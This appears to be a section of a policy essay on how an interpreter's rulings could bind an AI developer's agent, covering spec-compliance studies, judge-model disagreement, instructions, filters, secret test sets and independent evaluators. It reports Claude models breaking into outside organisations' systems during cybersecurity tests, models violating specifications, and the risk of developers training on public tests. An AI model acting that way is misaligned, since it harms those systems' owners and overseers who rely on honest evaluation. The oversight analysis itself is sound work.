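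### How closely released models follow their specifications

How well models follow their developers' existing rules gives some idea of what to expect from the fifth and sixth steps. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed, as a minimum standard, that a model should satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own judge model does the grading. It tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found that they did not consistently meet this standard.

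Rhodes and Singer, of the company Confidential Core AI, tested models on each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's strictest rules, those worded with "must" or "shall", in 58 of 160 tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 violated none of Anthropic's strictest rules in 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model violated them in three of 87.

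These figures exaggerate the difference between the companies. OpenAI's document seems harder to follow, since the two Claude models violated its strictest rules in about 19 per cent of tests. The version of GPT-4o was also sixteen months older than the specification. On a smaller set of tests, the newer GPT-5.5 violated 32 per cent of the strictest rules, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 22 and 23 per cent for the Claude models. Rhodes and Singer also found that the rules they extracted had often lost their qualifications, which makes models look worse than they are.

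Rhodes and Singer could not detect any tendency for models to follow their own developer's specification better than another company's, after adjusting for the difficulty of each document. This is weak evidence, because they compared only three models and one of them was older than its specification. But the result gives little reason to think that a sentence in a specification changes a model much by itself.

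The violation rate also depended heavily on which model judged the answers. On the same sample of GPT-4o's answers, the main judge, a Claude model, found violations of OpenAI's strictest rules in 35 per cent of tests, while a Google model found them in 22.5 per cent and an OpenAI model in 42.5 per cent. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the method is better at comparing models than at deciding whether one has met a fixed standard. Arbitrators who ordered a developer to pass a test would therefore have to specify who grades the answers.

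A developer's tests also tend to find the problems its staff thought to look for. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that it had seen no sign of such severe misbehaviour in its pre-release checks. It has since added tests for this behaviour.

Researchers are developing ways to search more widely. Anthropic describes a method of searching for whole categories of user requests that lead a model to act out of character. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports on more than 300,000 scenarios in which twelve models had to choose between competing values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent where the models strongly disagreed. An interpreter could use such disagreements to find unclear rules before anyone is harmed.

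Even after the new version passes the tests, some business customers stay on an older one because they have built their products around it, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. The critic is safer only if the developer also retires the old version or adds some other protection to it.

### Instructions and filters

The developer can add the interpreter's reading to the model's instructions without waiting for the training pipeline. This could take an afternoon, and the developer could correct a mistake just as quickly. If the developer published the instruction, outsiders could also compare it with the ruling.

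But the model may give an instruction too little weight, especially if it is one of many, and users can try to persuade the model to ignore it. The instruction also works only where the developer controls the text. Businesses that build products on a model usually write many of the instructions, and someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the developer's instructions.

A filter can block a request or an answer even when the model would have gone along with it. Some newer filters, such as SingGuard, which Rhodes and Singer mention, read a written policy each time they are used. An operator can change what they block by editing the policy, without retraining the filter. Outsiders can test a filter separately from the model if the developer gives them access.

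A filter usually only allows or blocks what it checks, whereas a trained model could decline to compile the file and still help the company answer its critic's complaints. A filter that checks each step separately may also miss the problem, because an agent compiles a file through dozens of searches that look harmless individually.

When violations are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. For example, if 100 out of a million requests concerned anonymous critics, a filter that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the rest would stop 95 forbidden requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Customers would soon press the developer to loosen the filter.

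Instructions and filters are most useful as interim measures, like the orders a national judge can make while waiting for the ECJ to rule. Training takes longer, but its effect remains wherever the weights are used, including at businesses that write their own instructions. Someone with the weights can still undo the change by training the model again. When the developer says the training is finished, a tester should switch off the instruction and the filter to see what the model does without them.

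### The missing independent judge

A ruling that enters a training pipeline is highly embedded by the definition used for courts, because the developer can carry it out without any government acting. The ruling can also change the model's behaviour directly. But that definition rests on the assumption that governments are the main obstacle. Here the developer lost the dispute, and all six steps require its cooperation.

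When a national court applied an ECJ ruling against customs officials, the judge did not work for the customs office. A judge model lacks this independence because the developer chooses it, writes its instructions and can replace it if its grades are inconvenient. The developer can therefore present its own reading as a judge's verdict, much as the Polish government could after it gained influence over the Constitutional Tribunal. It may do this without intending to evade the ruling, because staff who believe that the agent is useful and harmless will tend to resolve doubtful points in the agent's favour.

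Published test cases would supply part of what is missing. The interpreter could attach a set of requests and correct responses to each ruling, and anyone with an account could try them on the agent. But a developer could train its model on those requests, so the interpreter would have to keep other test requests secret and replace them regularly. The hidden benchmark in Chen and colleagues' experiment served this purpose, and the operating system prevented the agents from accessing it.

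Even a good secret test can only put an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to break the rule. If the agent responds correctly to all 300 requests in a random sample, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 1 per cent of such requests. If users made 100,000 such requests a year, that could still mean up to about 1,000 forbidden files.

With access to the developer's records, outside evaluators could also check whether the private grading instructions match the ruling, whether the examples cover difficult cases, and whether the version they tested is the one customers use. Abiri suggests that auditors should also monitor decisions in real use. This would reveal failures that invented requests miss, but the evaluators might have to read users' private conversations, so they would need strict limits on what they could see and keep.

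The pipeline also has no equivalent of a preliminary reference. A developer could be required to stop and ask the interpreter when its judge models disagree about an example, as they might about the woman who wants to give threats to the police. The developer would be tempted to call the answer obvious, as many top courts do with doubtful points of EU law. An evaluator could check for this by giving the same examples to other judge models and reporting disagreements that the developer had not referred to the interpreter.

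Such a procedure would need limits. The judges in He and colleagues' experiment disagreed so often that developers would overwhelm the interpreter if they referred every disagreement. They could instead group similar examples and refer one from each group. The interpreter would also have to answer within days or weeks, because at the ECJ's pace many models would be out of use before the answer came.

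An evaluator who finds that the agent still compiles files on critics must be able to do more than report it. She would be much closer to a national judge's position if the developer needed her approval to release a new version, which would require a law or a contract. The developer also should not be able to dismiss her or cut her funding, the way Meta can cut the Oversight Board's. Because a version she blocks may also contain an urgent security fix, she might let the developer release it with the compiling feature switched off until the agent passes her evaluation.
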